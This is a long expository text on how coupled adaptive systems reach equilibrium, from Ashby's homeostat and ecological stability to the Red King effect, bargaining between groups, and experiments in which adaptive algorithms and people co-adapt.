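Stable arrangements can exist even when the chance that any given arrangement is stable is very small. Suppose that chance is one in a million for a homeostat with ten units. Its ten uniselectors have about 95 trillion combinations of positions, so around 95 million of these would be stable. But if the machine tried one combination every two and a half seconds, it would take about a month on average to find a stable one.

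### Fewer links and weaker ones

Gardner found that removing links makes a system much more likely to be stable. To have a 75 per cent chance of being stable, a three-variable system had to lack about 37 per cent of its possible links, a five-variable system 65 per cent, and a ten-variable system 83 per cent, which leaves about fifteen links out of ninety. Ten-variable systems changed abruptly from almost never stable to almost always stable as the share of missing links rose past about 85 per cent.

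In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied this sharp transition mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* May considered systems with S species, where C is the chance that one species affects another, σ is the typical strength of an effect, and d is the strength with which each species limits itself. As Jacquet (2016) gives the result, a system can be stable only if

σ√(SC) < d.

According to the Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology research group, a large random system is almost surely stable below this threshold and almost surely unstable above it.

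The condition contains a square root because random effects partly cancel. About SC others act on each species, and their total effect grows only with the square root of that number. The species' self-limitation has to outweigh this total. If d is 1 and σ is 0.2, SC must be below 25. A system of a hundred parts or ten thousand can then be stable if each part has fewer than about 25 partners.

Stability also depends on the signs of the links. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) extends May's analysis and shows that predator–prey links, where one side gains and the other loses, are stabilising, while mutualistic links, which benefit both sides, and competitive links, which harm both, are destabilising. This agrees with the two-variable case, where a pair of self-correcting parts can be unstable only if their effects on each other have the same sign. But a stable balance between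 foxes and rabbits does not protect any particular rabbit.

May's result is about systems assembled at random, which many real systems are not. Jacquet points to tropical forests and coral reefs, which are complex yet persist. *Conditional random matrix ensembles and the stability of dynamical systems* criticises May's assumption that all links are drawn independently from the same distribution, and argues that no single property of a system, such as its diversity, determines its chance of being stable.

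Parts can also meet a stricter standard than stability, called contraction, in which paths from different starting points converge. Neuroscience News' *Math Shows How Brain Stays Stable Amid Internal Noise* describes work led by Leo Kozachkov on contracting networks. Many such networks can be combined without losing overall stability, but only if the links between them are suitable. The two rooms with thermostats were each contracting on their own, but overheated because they affected each other too strongly.

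These exceptions matter less for a system that draws its connections at random, as the homeostat does. For such a system, the odds in the table give the chance that a trial will succeed.

### How long the search takes

A search takes 1/p trials on average, where p is the chance that a trial succeeds. A four-unit homeostat that redrew all sixteen connections together, with weights like those of Cima and colleagues, would need about 27 trials, or a little over a minute at the machine's usual pace. Seven units would need about 1,600 trials, or more than an hour, and eight would need nearly six hours.

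Ashby worked out a similar case, in which one setting has to suit several environments. If one setting in ten suits each environment, independently of the rest, and finding a setting for a single environment takes a second, then finding one that suits N environments takes 10ᴺ⁻¹ seconds on average. Three environments take 100 seconds. Twenty environments take about 320 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe, and a machine that searched a thousand times faster would still need 320 million years. Ashby considered success at the millionth trial "equivalent to failure".

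The same arithmetic applies when the environments are partners and one party has to suit twenty of them with a single setting, even if none of them ever changes.

The delay comes from requiring every variable to be stable at the same time. Ashby compared three ways 1,000 variables might reach stability if each has an even chance of doing so in any second.

Suppose 1,000 events each have a one-half chance of success every second. If all of them must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If successes are kept and each event starts only after the previous one succeeds, the average wait is N/p = 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The first edition of *Design for a Brain* gives about 8 minutes for this second case, which doesn't match its own formula.

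If the variables search independently and at the same time, each takes two seconds on average, but the whole system has to wait for the slowest. About half of those still searching succeed each second, so about one is left after ten seconds, and the last takes about 11 seconds on average. Ashby's figure was half a second. Neither correction affects his conclusion, because the gap between minutes and 10²⁹¹ centuries is so large.

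He also gave an example from traffic. Suppose you want to see cars whose number plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, in that order. If the ten cars have to come one directly after another, you will wait for about 10 billion cars. If you can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and ignore the cars in between, you need about 100. (Ashby said fifty, but each digit takes ten cars on average.)

### Adapting in parts

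Independent searches are quick, but unconnected parts cannot deal with an environment whose own parts interact. Ashby therefore proposed the multistable system, whose subsystems are connected only some of the time. For example, a variable that responds only above a threshold stays constant through small disturbances. While it is constant, the variables on either side cannot affect each other through it.

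Ashby's example was learning to drive. A learner can practise steering on an open, level road while ignoring the gears, and can practise changing gear on a bench without steering. The two skills interact on a sharp corner, because the driver has to slow down and change gear before turning.

Ashby showed that if a system has only k variables active at a time on average, it is as hard to stabilise as a fully connected system of k variables, however many variables it has in total. This helps only if k is small, because a random, fully connected system of ten variables is almost never stable.

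The system can search in parts without a separate mechanism to make it do so. Ashby imagined an environment with eight variables that could become stable either as two independent groups of four or as one group of eight. Cima and colleagues estimate that a random group of four is stable about once in 27 draws and a group of eight about once in 8,300. The system will therefore almost certainly find a stable group of four first, and will keep it while the search continues among the other variables. Ashby compared this to a chemical reaction that could in principle occur when thirteen molecules collide at once, but in practice occurs through a series of much likelier collisions between a few.

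Some problems can be learned in parts only if the parts come in a certain order. In experiments by Wolfe and Cowles, chimpanzees learned to open puzzle boxes for tokens only if they had already learned well how to exchange the tokens for fruit. They could not learn the whole task at once.

Ashby tried to build a system of this kind, the DAMS ("Dispersive and Multistable System"), which ashby.info describes as 100 valves connected at random. It also contained neon lamps, which could serve as thresholds because they conduct only when the voltage is high enough. He refers to the equations of a "Mark 13" on one of his index cards.

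Whether the remedy works depends on the environment as well as the machine. In the revised edition's chapter *Adaptation in the multistable system*, Ashby distinguished environments whose subsystems communicate a great deal from those whose subsystems communicate little. If everything in the environment affects everything else, no part can settle while the others keep changing, so the machine must again search for an equilibrium of all the parts at once.

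### What loose connections cost

When a multistable system learns something new, it may change step-mechanisms that an earlier adaptation depends on. Ashby thought that human memory has the same weakness. In an experiment by Müller and Pilzecker, people who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while people who spent the half-hour learning something else recalled 26 per cent.

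Two adaptations that each work well can also combine badly. Ashby imagined a kitten that has learned to go right up to its warm mother when cold and to red meat when hungry. If it is both cold and hungry when it first sees a fire, it may go right up to the fire. The burn then triggers a change, so the kitten can correct the mistake only after being hurt.

A third drawback is that parts may stop responding to each other. In one homeostat experiment, Ashby repeatedly moved the magnet of unit 1 through the same angle, which affected unit 2 through unit 2's uniselector. The uniselector stepped to a new setting whenever the effect pushed unit 2 to its critical state. After the fourth step, the effect was small, and the uniselector stayed at that setting. Ashby called this habituation, and expected the parts of a multistable system to disturb one another less and less over time.

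Loose connections make it easier for each party to settle, which is useful when the disturbance is noise. But a party in trouble can influence its partner's settings only by disturbing it, so loose connections can also take away that influence.

Ashby saw that habituation alone could not produce co-ordination, because it tends to divide the whole into independent parts. He argued that ultrastability would still select useful interactions, since harmful ones keep triggering changes. He acknowledged that he could not prove this would be enough for ten billion neurons in a complicated environment.

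### Harm during the search

For Ashby, a great advantage of adapting in parts was that it shortens "the dangerous period of error-making". An average search time leaves out how dangerous each error is. Let p be the chance that a trial succeeds, and h the chance that a failed trial kills the searcher. The searcher's chance s of living to see a success satisfies

s = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)s, which gives s = p/(p + h − ph).

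If one trial in ten succeeds and one failure in twenty is fatal, the searcher has a 69 per cent chance of surviving the search. If only one trial in a hundred succeeds, the chance drops to 17 per cent. A harder search is therefore more dangerous even when each failure carries the same risk.

Harm that accumulates has a similar effect. An animal with enough food for twenty trials has about a 12 per cent chance of running out before it succeeds in the easier search, and about an 82 per cent chance in the harder one.

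The animal can't escape this just by making its trials quicker, because it takes time to find out that a good setting works. The danger can also differ between the two parties. If failed trials endanger only one of them, the other will always survive until equilibrium, whichever searches faster.

A party that dies also stops vetoing, and the other may then settle without it. Someone who studied only the pairs in which both parties survived and settled would find every party within its limits and would miss those that died before settling.

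## Weaker and slower parties: who does the adapting

Two parties can reach an equilibrium after one of them has made all the changes and taken all the risk, and which one does so depends on how they differ. A party may be weaker because it has little effect on its partner, changes its settings slowly, can be harmed by a small deviation, or has few settings to try. A party can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, a tenant may respond to the landlord quickly and still have almost no effect on the rent.

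### Dominance

In Ashby's terms, A *dominates* B if B's behaviour depends on A but A's does not depend on B.

Dominance has little to do with strength. In one of Ashby's examples, a compressor pumps air into a cylinder with a pressure dial, and a pipe leads from the cylinder to a tap that lets air escape. All the air and energy flow towards the tap. Yet the tap dominates the dial, because turning the tap changes the dial's reading and the reading has no effect on the tap.

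Dominance also depends on indirect effects. If A acts on B, B on C, and C on A, none of them dominates another. A tenant with no direct effect on the landlord may influence a newspaper that the landlord reads.

Dominance can also shift while the wiring stays the same. In a four-variable system that Ashby drew, variable 1 dominates variable 3 when variable 1 is held constant, but variable 3 dominates variable 1 when variable 2 is held constant. A constant part no longer responds to the others, but its value still affects them, so a part can become dominant if it stops changing.

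A pair is easier to stabilise when one unit dominates the other. In the simplified homeostat pair,

dx/dt = −x + ay and dy/dt = −y + bx,

deviations grow or shrink at the rates −1 ± √(ab). If unit 2 has no effect on unit 1, a is zero and both rates are −1, whatever b is. The dominated unit cannot make the pair unstable, but it also cannot change the conditions it has to live with. If none of its settings suits those conditions, it will search for ever, like the unit with the steady push.

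Most weak parties have some effect on their partners, but the effect may be too small to start a search. When this pair is at rest, x = ay. If a is 0.2 and unit 1's critical state is at 1, a steady disturbance would have to hold unit 2 at 5 before unit 1 began to search. If unit 2 comes to harm at 2, that is much too late. With a at 0.8, unit 1 would begin to search when unit 2 reached 1.25, which leaves some time before unit 2 comes to harm.

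### Settling by no longer responding

In the experiment where Ashby repeatedly moved unit 1's magnet through the same angle, unit 2 was dominated and could not stop the pushes. Its uniselector could change only how strongly they affected it, and stayed at the first setting that made the effect too small to matter.

Ashby then let the two units act on each other, with both effects passing through uniselectors. The first two pushes each drove unit 2 to its critical state and started a search. After that, the same push no longer did so. The pair had again settled on a weaker response, although this time unit 2 could act on unit 1.

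His explanation was that a large response tends to destroy the conditions that made it large, while a small one leaves its conditions alone. A larger push should therefore make the search longer. If a uniselector draws a weight at random between −1 and 1, and the critical state is at 1, half of all weights keep the response to a push of 2 within that limit, but only a tenth do so for a push of 10. The search therefore takes an average of two draws in the first case and ten in the second.

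Something similar happens in snails. G. Humphrey, whose experiments Ashby cites, tapped the surface a snail was resting on, which made it withdraw into its shell. When the taps were light and frequent, the snail soon stopped reacting, but when they were heavy it went on reacting indefinitely. Fatigue would have produced the opposite result, because heavy taps cause more vigorous withdrawals.

A homeostat unit can solve its whole problem by becoming insensitive, because only the magnet's angle counts. But an animal's essential variables may go outside their safe limits whether or not it responds. When Jennings dropped the single-celled *Paramecium* into a weak salt solution, it made avoiding movements for a while and then swam about as before. He added that this happens only if the solution is not strong enough to be directly destructive. An observer could not tell from the end of the avoiding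 movements which sort of solution the animal was in, at least until it died.

### One draw a second against one in ten

Speed has a different effect. Suppose two units are stable together only if their effects on each other have opposite signs, and both effects start out positive. While the pair is unstable, one unit redraws the sign of its effect every second and the other every ten seconds. Each redraw has a one-in-two chance of making the signs opposite.

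The slow unit redraws only if the fast unit's first nine redraws all fail, which has a probability of (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. In the other 511 cases, the fast unit does all the adapting and the slow unit keeps its setting. If they took turns redrawing at the same speed, the unit that went first would make the successful draw two times in three.

Ashby used a principle from chemistry to explain adaptation in parts. When two processes can cause the same change, the faster one uses up most of the material before the slower one gets to it. The same principle applies to the pair, since the fast unit usually removes the instability before the slow unit can act.

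The slow unit is this well protected only because the search is easy. If one redraw in ten succeeds, the slow unit redraws in 39 per cent of searches, and if one in a hundred succeeds, it redraws in 91 per cent. When the search is hard, both parties will probably have to change.

The fast unit must also give each setting time to work, which is why Ashby built a pause into the homeostat's uniselectors. Suppose a good setting needs three seconds to bring the magnets back within limits. A unit that redraws every second will discard good settings and stop only after three good draws in a row, which takes 14 draws on average. The slow unit now gets a turn in 274 cases out of 512. A fast learner can easily make this mistake with a slow partner, because the partner responds too slowly to reveal at once whether the last change worked.

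Keeping its setting helps the slow unit only if the setting was good for it. Suppose the unit with the positive effect gets the larger share of something both units need. A slow unit that starts out positive will almost always keep the larger share, but if both units start out negative, the slow one will almost always end up with the smaller share.

Slowness is a disadvantage when the slow unit has to get back within its limits without help. The fast unit may already be within its own limits and have stopped searching. If each second out of bounds carries a 5 per cent risk of death, and half of all redraws would work, a unit that redraws every ten seconds has a 43 per cent chance of surviving its search, compared with 90 per cent for one that redraws every second.

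All this concerns how quickly a unit changes its settings. A unit can also be slow to respond under the settings it already has, and that may make the pair unstable. Consider

dx/dt = m(−2x + 3y) and dy/dt = −2x + y,

where m is the speed of x's responses. Left to itself, y would run away, and only the response of x holds it back. The pair is stable if m is greater than 1/2. Below that, x responds too late and both variables diverge, though neither party's rule has changed direction.

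### Low tolerance and few options

The party that reaches its critical state first also tends to do more of the adapting. If one flatmate cannot stand more than three dirty plates in the sink and the other doesn't mind ten, the first will do nearly all the washing-up, even if both are equally quick at it, because the pile never gets to ten.

A fragile party needs to react early, so it is likely to be in the first flatmate's position. Suppose a shared deviation doubles every second until one of two units finds a setting that stops it. The fragile unit comes to harm at 8 and the sturdy one at 64. If each starts searching three seconds before it would come to harm, the fragile unit starts at 1 and the sturdy one at 8. With one draw a second and an even chance of success on each, the fragile unit gets three draws before the sturdy one starts. All three fail one time in eight, and the fragile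 unit then comes to harm just as the sturdy one starts to search.

The fragile unit could react later and leave more of the adapting to its partner, but it could then try fewer random settings before it came to harm.

A party may also have too few settings. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, is that only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety of outcomes that disturbances produce. If any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, a party with three responses to twelve disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below four.

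The same limit appears in a random search. If each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting the partner, a uniselector with 25 positions has a 93 per cent chance of containing at least one that works. With five positions, the chance is 41 per cent. A party with no setting that works cannot settle until its partner changes, however fast it searches.

A party with only one setting cannot adapt. If its partner can, the partner will have to do all the adapting, as the uniselector did in most of the homeostat experiments.

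### The Red King effect

Biologists have studied the same question in species that evolve together. Under the Red Queen hypothesis, a species that evolves slowly falls behind its predators, prey or parasites. In mutualisms, by contrast, where two species benefit each other, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued in *The Red King Effect* that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

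*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) explains the idea with the game of chicken, following economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other, who can still steer, will swerve. A companion chapter by Bergstrom and Lachmann, *The Red King Effect*, compares slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which makes a threat believable.

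Species do not make threats, so the result needs a mechanism. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the original model. Each cell in the table below lists the payoff to species 1, then the payoff to species 2.

| | Species 2 gives way | Species 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 holds out | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Species 1 gives way | k, k | 1, 2 |

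Each species does best when it holds out and the other gives way, but both get nothing if both hold out. If both give way, each gets k, a number below 2.

Each species begins with some members that hold out and some that give way, and the behaviour with the higher average payoff spreads. Let y be the share of species 2 that holds out. In species 1, the average payoff is 2(1 − y) for holding out and k(1 − y) + y for giving way, so holding out does better only if y is less than (2 − k)/(3 − k). By symmetry, species 2 has the same threshold.

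If k is 1.5, the threshold is one third. Suppose species 2 evolves so fast that it settles before the mixture in species 1 has noticeably changed. If more than a third of species 1 is holding out, giving way does better in species 2 and takes over there. Holding out then does better in species 1, which slowly moves to its preferred outcome. If every starting mixture is equally likely, species 1 gets that outcome two thirds of the time.

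For other values of k, the slow species wins from a share 1/(3 − k) of starting points. At k = 1 neither species has an advantage, and at k = 0.5 the slow one wins from only 40 per cent of starting points. When k is low, both species do poorly if both give way, so holding out is more often the better choice at the start. The fast species adopts it first, and the slow one has to give way. The Red King effect therefore depends on which behaviour is more successful while the outcome is still undecided.

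Veller and colleagues also found that the effect can reverse with time. They simulated finite populations in which chance and rare mutations occasionally move a pair from one equilibrium to the other. After 50 generations, their results mostly resembled the original model's. In the long run (roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations in small populations), they were often the opposite. With k at 1.5, a species that evolved slowly because natural selection acted weakly on it had an advantage at first and a disadvantage later. With k at 0.5, the disadvantage came first.

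The first reversal happens because a species has to accept a loss to leave the outcome it prefers. Its members' payoff falls from 2 to 1.5 when they start to give way. Weak selection does less to prevent a change that lowers payoffs, so the weakly selected species drifts out of its preferred outcome more often.

The source of the slowness also matters. Longer generations or fewer mutations made almost no difference in the long run. A species that mutates often is usually the one that moves into an equilibrium but also the one that moves out again, and the two effects cancel. In large populations under strong selection, the long run is so far off that only the short-run result is relevant.

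Other changes to the model can remove or reverse the slow species' advantage. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can each transfer the advantage from one species to the other. *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale, 2013) shows that the slower species may lose its advantage if more than two individuals interact at once.

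Veller and colleagues found that when one side's gain is the other's loss, faster evolution is better whatever its source. Their model is a game in which one species gains when the two match and the other gains when they don't. One of them would always gain by changing, so in Ashby's terms one or the other vetoes every proposed equilibrium. If the fast side takes one second to get out of a losing position and the slow side takes ten, the fast side is ahead for ten seconds in every eleven. Ashby's bird and butterfly are in this kind of contest.

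The homeostat does not closely resemble either case. A fast species moves towards whatever benefits it at the moment, which can lead it to accept the smaller share. A uniselector picks settings at random, so the fast unit has no bias towards the smaller share beyond what its partner's current setting creates.

### When the smaller group learns faster

A minority group can be the fast party simply because of its size. If a group of 100 people has 90 majority members and 10 minority members, and pairs meet at random, 91 per cent of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, while 10 per cent of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore get about nine times as much practice at dealing with the other group. Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* showed that this can leave a minority with less even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups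 do not otherwise differ.

O'Connor tested this with simulated people who divide a resource of 10. Each can demand a low amount L, an equal share of 5, or a high amount 10 − L. If the two demands total more than 10, both get nothing. Each person remembers a limited number of past encounters with each group and makes whichever demand would have done best in those encounters. When L was 3, 4 or 4.5, the larger the majority, the more likely it was to get the high share. When L was 1 or 2, the minority had the advantage, though a smaller one, because most runs ended in equal shares.

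The reversal comes between L = 2 and L = 3 because of what the demands earn at the start, when a person is about equally likely to face any of the three. A low demand always succeeds and earns L. A high demand succeeds only against a low one, so it earns (10 − L)/3 on average, which is less than L when L is above 2.5. Above that value, the group that learns faster is more likely to learn to ask for little, and the slower group learns to ask for a lot.

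Realistic additions to the model mostly hurt the minority. When O'Connor made people risk-averse, so that they preferred a small, certain amount to a gamble, the minority lost its advantage even when L was 2. In another version, people were suspicious of a group they had never met and sometimes opened with a high demand. As this became more common, with L at 3 and a 90 per cent majority, the share of runs in which the majority got more rose from 20 to about 85 per cent. Existing discrimination had a similar effect, because the minority adapted to it quickly when it might have done better to hold out.

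The effect also depends on how people learn. In Bruner's models, which treat the population as infinitely large, it disappears if everyone switches to the best response at a rate that doesn't depend on how much it would raise their payoff, because both groups then adapt equally fast. The laboratory study *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* found lower payoffs for minorities among 112 participants. This gives the theory some support, but the sample is small for such a broad social claim.

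O'Connor connects these results to earlier work by the economist Peyton Young, who proved that in a similar bargaining model the group with the shorter memory does worse in the long run. People who remember more encounters are less likely to change their demands after a few unusual ones. On this account, a club, a union or a written record could help a weak group by making it slower to change its demands, even without giving it new power to punish anyone.

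### Leaders and followers

The slow party in these models does not know that the other will adapt to it. If it did, it could choose its position accordingly. Game theorists call a player who moves first in this way the *leader* and the player who responds the *follower*. If the leader makes its best choice given the follower's best response, the outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

The payoffs in the Red King table show the advantage of foresight. A leader in the place of species 1 would hold out, the follower would give way, and the leader would get 2. A slow party that was equally likely to be in either position, and stayed there, would get 2 half the time and 1 the other half.

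Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied how speed determines which side leads when both are still learning. They considered an organisation that uses an algorithm to judge people who adapt to it, such as a bank that uses credit scores. Researchers had usually assumed that the organisation leads, because it publishes a rule and people respond. Zrnic and colleagues showed that the people can lead if the organisation updates its rule much faster than people change their behaviour.

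If a spam filter, for example, stays the same for months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it now. If it retrains every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. They have to choose messages that will do well against the filter after it has retrained on those messages. In a real case from the same source, drivers for a ride-sharing company logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and logged back on at the higher fares.

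The slow side leads in this sense only if the fast side has time to get close to its best response between the slow side's moves, and if the slow side learns from how the fast side reacts. A homeostat unit that redraws every ten seconds meets at most the first condition, because its draws don't depend on what its partner will do next.

Leading is not always an advantage, either. In the matching game between antagonistic species, the leader always loses because the follower sees its choice and picks the reply that beats it. In other games, both sides prefer the same order. Zrnic and colleagues proved that in one setting using logistic regression, a common statistical method, both the organisation and the people do better when the people lead. In that setting, people can change how they appear to the algorithm but not what they really are.

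One side may also be able to choose its speed. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, the organisation has enough data and computing power to update either faster or slower than the people do, so it can choose who leads. A party that is slow because it cannot go faster leads only as long as this suits its partner.

Leadership also changes what it means for a party to be content with an equilibrium. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that when one learner improves steadily on its own, any stable resting point is at least locally the best for it. With several learners, a stable resting point need not be even locally the best for each of them.

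In the earlier pair with the speed m, suppose x's cost is x² − 3xy, y's cost is −y²/2 + 2xy, and each party keeps moving in whichever direction lowers its own cost. This gives the same equations, and if x is fast enough, both come to rest at zero. If x stayed at zero whatever y did, zero would be y's worst value, since moving either way would lower y's cost. But x follows y and settles at 1.5y, which makes y's cost 2.5y², so zero is y's best value once x's response is taken into account. An observer who checked only whether y could lower its cost with x held fixed would wrongly conclude that y was stuck at its worst value.

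The faster party is the follower only if it responds to each move as it comes. In experiments with people, Chasnov (2024, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*) found that a fast-learning machine could manipulate a person's behaviour by adjusting its policy, the rule that determines its response to each action. A person who adapts to such a rule becomes the follower, however slowly they adapt.

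## Experiments with people and adaptive machines

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) describes web browser experiments showing that a machine's choice of rule can turn people into followers. Participants had to slide a mouse or a finger from side to side to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. An algorithm controlled a second quantity that also affected the bar but was hidden from participants. *Scientific Reports* published the study in August 2025.

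Let h be the person's position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right, and let m be the machine's. The height of the bar depended on the person's cost,

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125,

while the machine had a cost of its own,

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm.

The person's cost reaches its minimum of zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, and the machine's does so when h and m are both 0. Their aims were therefore different but not opposite.

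The researchers tested three algorithms, each on a different group of 20 people. Each session lasted 10 to 14 minutes and was split into trials of 20 or 40 seconds. The program reversed the direction of the mouse at random between trials, so people could not just go back to a spot they remembered.

The algorithms all adjust continually by a fixed rule, whereas the homeostat waits for a critical state and then draws new settings at random. The experiments therefore test where two adaptive systems come to rest together, but not whether ultrastability would get them there.

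### A machine that copies

The simplest algorithm was gradient descent on the machine's own cost, which here means moving part of the way towards the person's position at every step:

m_new = m − α(m − h).

The researchers tried seven speeds, from α = 0 to α = 1. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and the person's best reply was to go to −0.2 as well, which is the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1 the machine copied the person's position at once, so m always equaled h. The person's cost was then 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. A person who led, knowing how the machine would reply, would choose the same point.

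People's positions shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the machine's slowest speed to the human-led equilibrium at its fastest. According to the formulas, this shift lowers the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's at 0.020.

Participants could benefit without understanding any of this, because the bar they saw already reflected the machine's reply. They only had to find where the bar was shortest. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift would not have happened if people had also used gradient descent, treating the machine's position as fixed at each step. They would then have reached the Nash equilibrium whatever the machine's speed.

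The result at α = 0 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its Nash position and only the person had to find the equilibrium. But Isa (2024) found the same shift in simulations where both sides adapted and controlled many more quantities, 64 on one side and 128 on the other.

### A machine that predicts

The next algorithm used a rule of the form m = Lh, starting with L = 1. In every second trial, it added a small constant to its own position. By comparing trials with and without the constant, it estimated how far the person moved for each unit the machine moved. It then chose the L that would minimise its cost function if people kept responding in that way.

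People's responses changed because each new rule changed what was best for them. If people respond perfectly, the first estimate is −0.2, which makes the machine raise L to 1.17. The next estimate is −0.35, and L rises to 1.26. L eventually settles at about 1.35 and the estimate at about −0.54, where each side's expectation of the other is correct.

At that point the person's cost is 0.060 and the machine's is 0.043, more than double the machine's cost when it simply copied. A higher L gives the person more influence over m, which the person wants to be near 0.7. The machine was choosing the best reply to people's current behaviour without accounting for how that reply would change their behaviour. The experiment only partly supports this, because the change in L over ten rounds was statistically significant but the change in people's positions was not.

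### A machine that gets its way

The last algorithm also used m = Lh but did not predict people's behavior. It tried one value of L, then a slightly different one, compared its own cost for each, and moved L in the direction that had lowered the cost. After ten rounds, people had moved from the human-led equilibrium towards 0, the machine's optimum.

The arithmetic shows why they went there. With m = Lh, the person's cost is

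(1/2 − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125.

The sign of the middle term determines which way the person should move from zero. When L is 1, the term is negative, so moving right shortens the bar. As L falls, the advantage of moving right shrinks, and at L = 5/11 the middle term disappears, leaving about 0.40h² + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0. A person who searches the whole screen for the shortest bar will find it where the machine's cost is zero. The person has chosen correctly, because under the machine's rule every other position gives a longer bar.

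The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible. But with only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and the final values of L still differed from 5/11. The direction of the shift is therefore much clearer than its exact end point.

The table shows the costs at each predicted resting place, calculated from the two formulas.

| Machine's method | Resting place (h, m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
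|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Predicts the person's response | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts L to lower its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Even the machine that reached its own target outcome left people better off than the Nash equilibrium would have. Of the methods in the table, only copying and predicting give people a lower cost than this machine did.

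The machine that copied and the machine that reached its preferred outcome both responded to the person immediately, so speed alone does not explain who led. The second machine led because it also revised its rule slowly, once every 40 seconds, which gave people time to settle into their best reply before each revision.

If the person's cost were an essential variable with a limit of 0.09, an ultrastable system in the person's place would keep searching at L = 5/11, because the cost there never falls below 0.096. The participants had instructions to make the bar as short as possible, but no limit to keep it under, so their stopping showed only that they had reached the best position available under the machine's rule.

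A stubborn participant could have done better in the end. If a person always keeps h at 0.2, the machine's cost is 0.04(L²/2 − L + 1), which is lowest at L = 1, so the same algorithm will slowly raise L again. The person's cost starts at 0.112, higher than the 0.096 they would get by giving in. It drops below 0.096 after about eight rounds, or a little over five minutes, and keeps falling towards 0.080. But the participant would have had to put up with a taller bar for most of the session, against instructions, with no way of knowing that they would end up better off.

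### A machine that looks for the person's optimum

In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) used similar methods for the opposite purpose. Participants had to keep a circle small. Its radius was h²/2 + m²/2, so the best outcome was for h and m to both be zero. The machine could observe only the person's actions, not the radius or the formula.

The algorithm keeps a running guess, ĥ and m̂, at the best pair of positions. In one trial the machine stays at m̂, and the person's position in that trial becomes the new ĥ. In another it follows the rule m = m̂ + (h − ĥ), so that every step the person takes moves the machine by the same amount. The person can now steer the machine. If m″ is where the machine ends up, the new guess is

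m̂_new = m̂ + α(m″ − m̂).

The researchers set α to 1, so the machine simply adopted the position to which the person had steered it.

For example, suppose ĥ is already 0 but m̂ is 0.4. The circle is smallest when the person moves to −0.2, which brings the machine down to 0.2. The person goes only halfway because their own distance from zero also enlarges the circle. The error halves each round, reaching 0.1 after the second and about a thousandth of its original size after the tenth.

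Eighty people played this version, ten for each of the machine's eight starting guesses. The machine's guess moved quickly to the best pair, much as the equations predict. It also did so in three larger versions, with 20 people each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. People found it harder to control two numbers, so the researchers gave them 25 seconds per trial instead of ten.

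The circle is a rather easy test because both sides share one cost. We can apply the same method to the bar, where the costs conflict. If people again give their best reply to each rule, the guesses settle at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. The person's cost there is zero, and the machine's original cost would be 0.185, more than nine times what it was when the machine copied. Isa and colleagues say their algorithm also converged in pilot experiments with the bar game's costs, but they don't report the data.

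In both studies, the participants' role is to find the best position that the machine's current rule allows, but the machines revise that rule differently. The pair settles at the machine's optimum if the machine revises the rule to better meet its own objective, and at the participants' optimum if it goes where they steer it. An observer who saw only that a pair had stopped changing could not tell which optimum it had reached.

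It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary life. In both studies the experimenters decided what people should want, which Isa and colleagues describe as a key limitation. They suggest testing the algorithm on exoskeletons, since people are known to walk in ways that save energy, and researchers can measure the energy they use from their breathing. The bar-game participants also received two dollars however tall the bar was, so they had nothing at stake. A few minutes of moving a mouse is too short for people to tire or lose a skill.

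Isa's algorithm also relies on people continuing to try. If someone leaves the mouse alone, h stays constant, and after one round the machine's guess stops changing, whatever its value. The machine therefore cannot distinguish a person who has given up from one who is satisfied. The researchers screened out participants who repeatedly failed attention checks, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who give up.

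*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* shows the same problem more directly. It describes a controller that estimates, from a person's movements, how much weight they give to following a target. When ten participants were active, the estimate rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds. When they followed an instruction to be passive, it dropped quickly and stayed low. The low estimate is reasonable if a passive person doesn't care about the target, but the controller would produce the same estimate for someone too tired or too weak to move.

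### A cursor driven by muscles

The bar and the circle each depended on one simple formula. A neural interface, which translates signals from the body into commands for a device, is closer to practical use. Engineers call the interface *co-adaptive* if it adapts while its user is still learning to control it.

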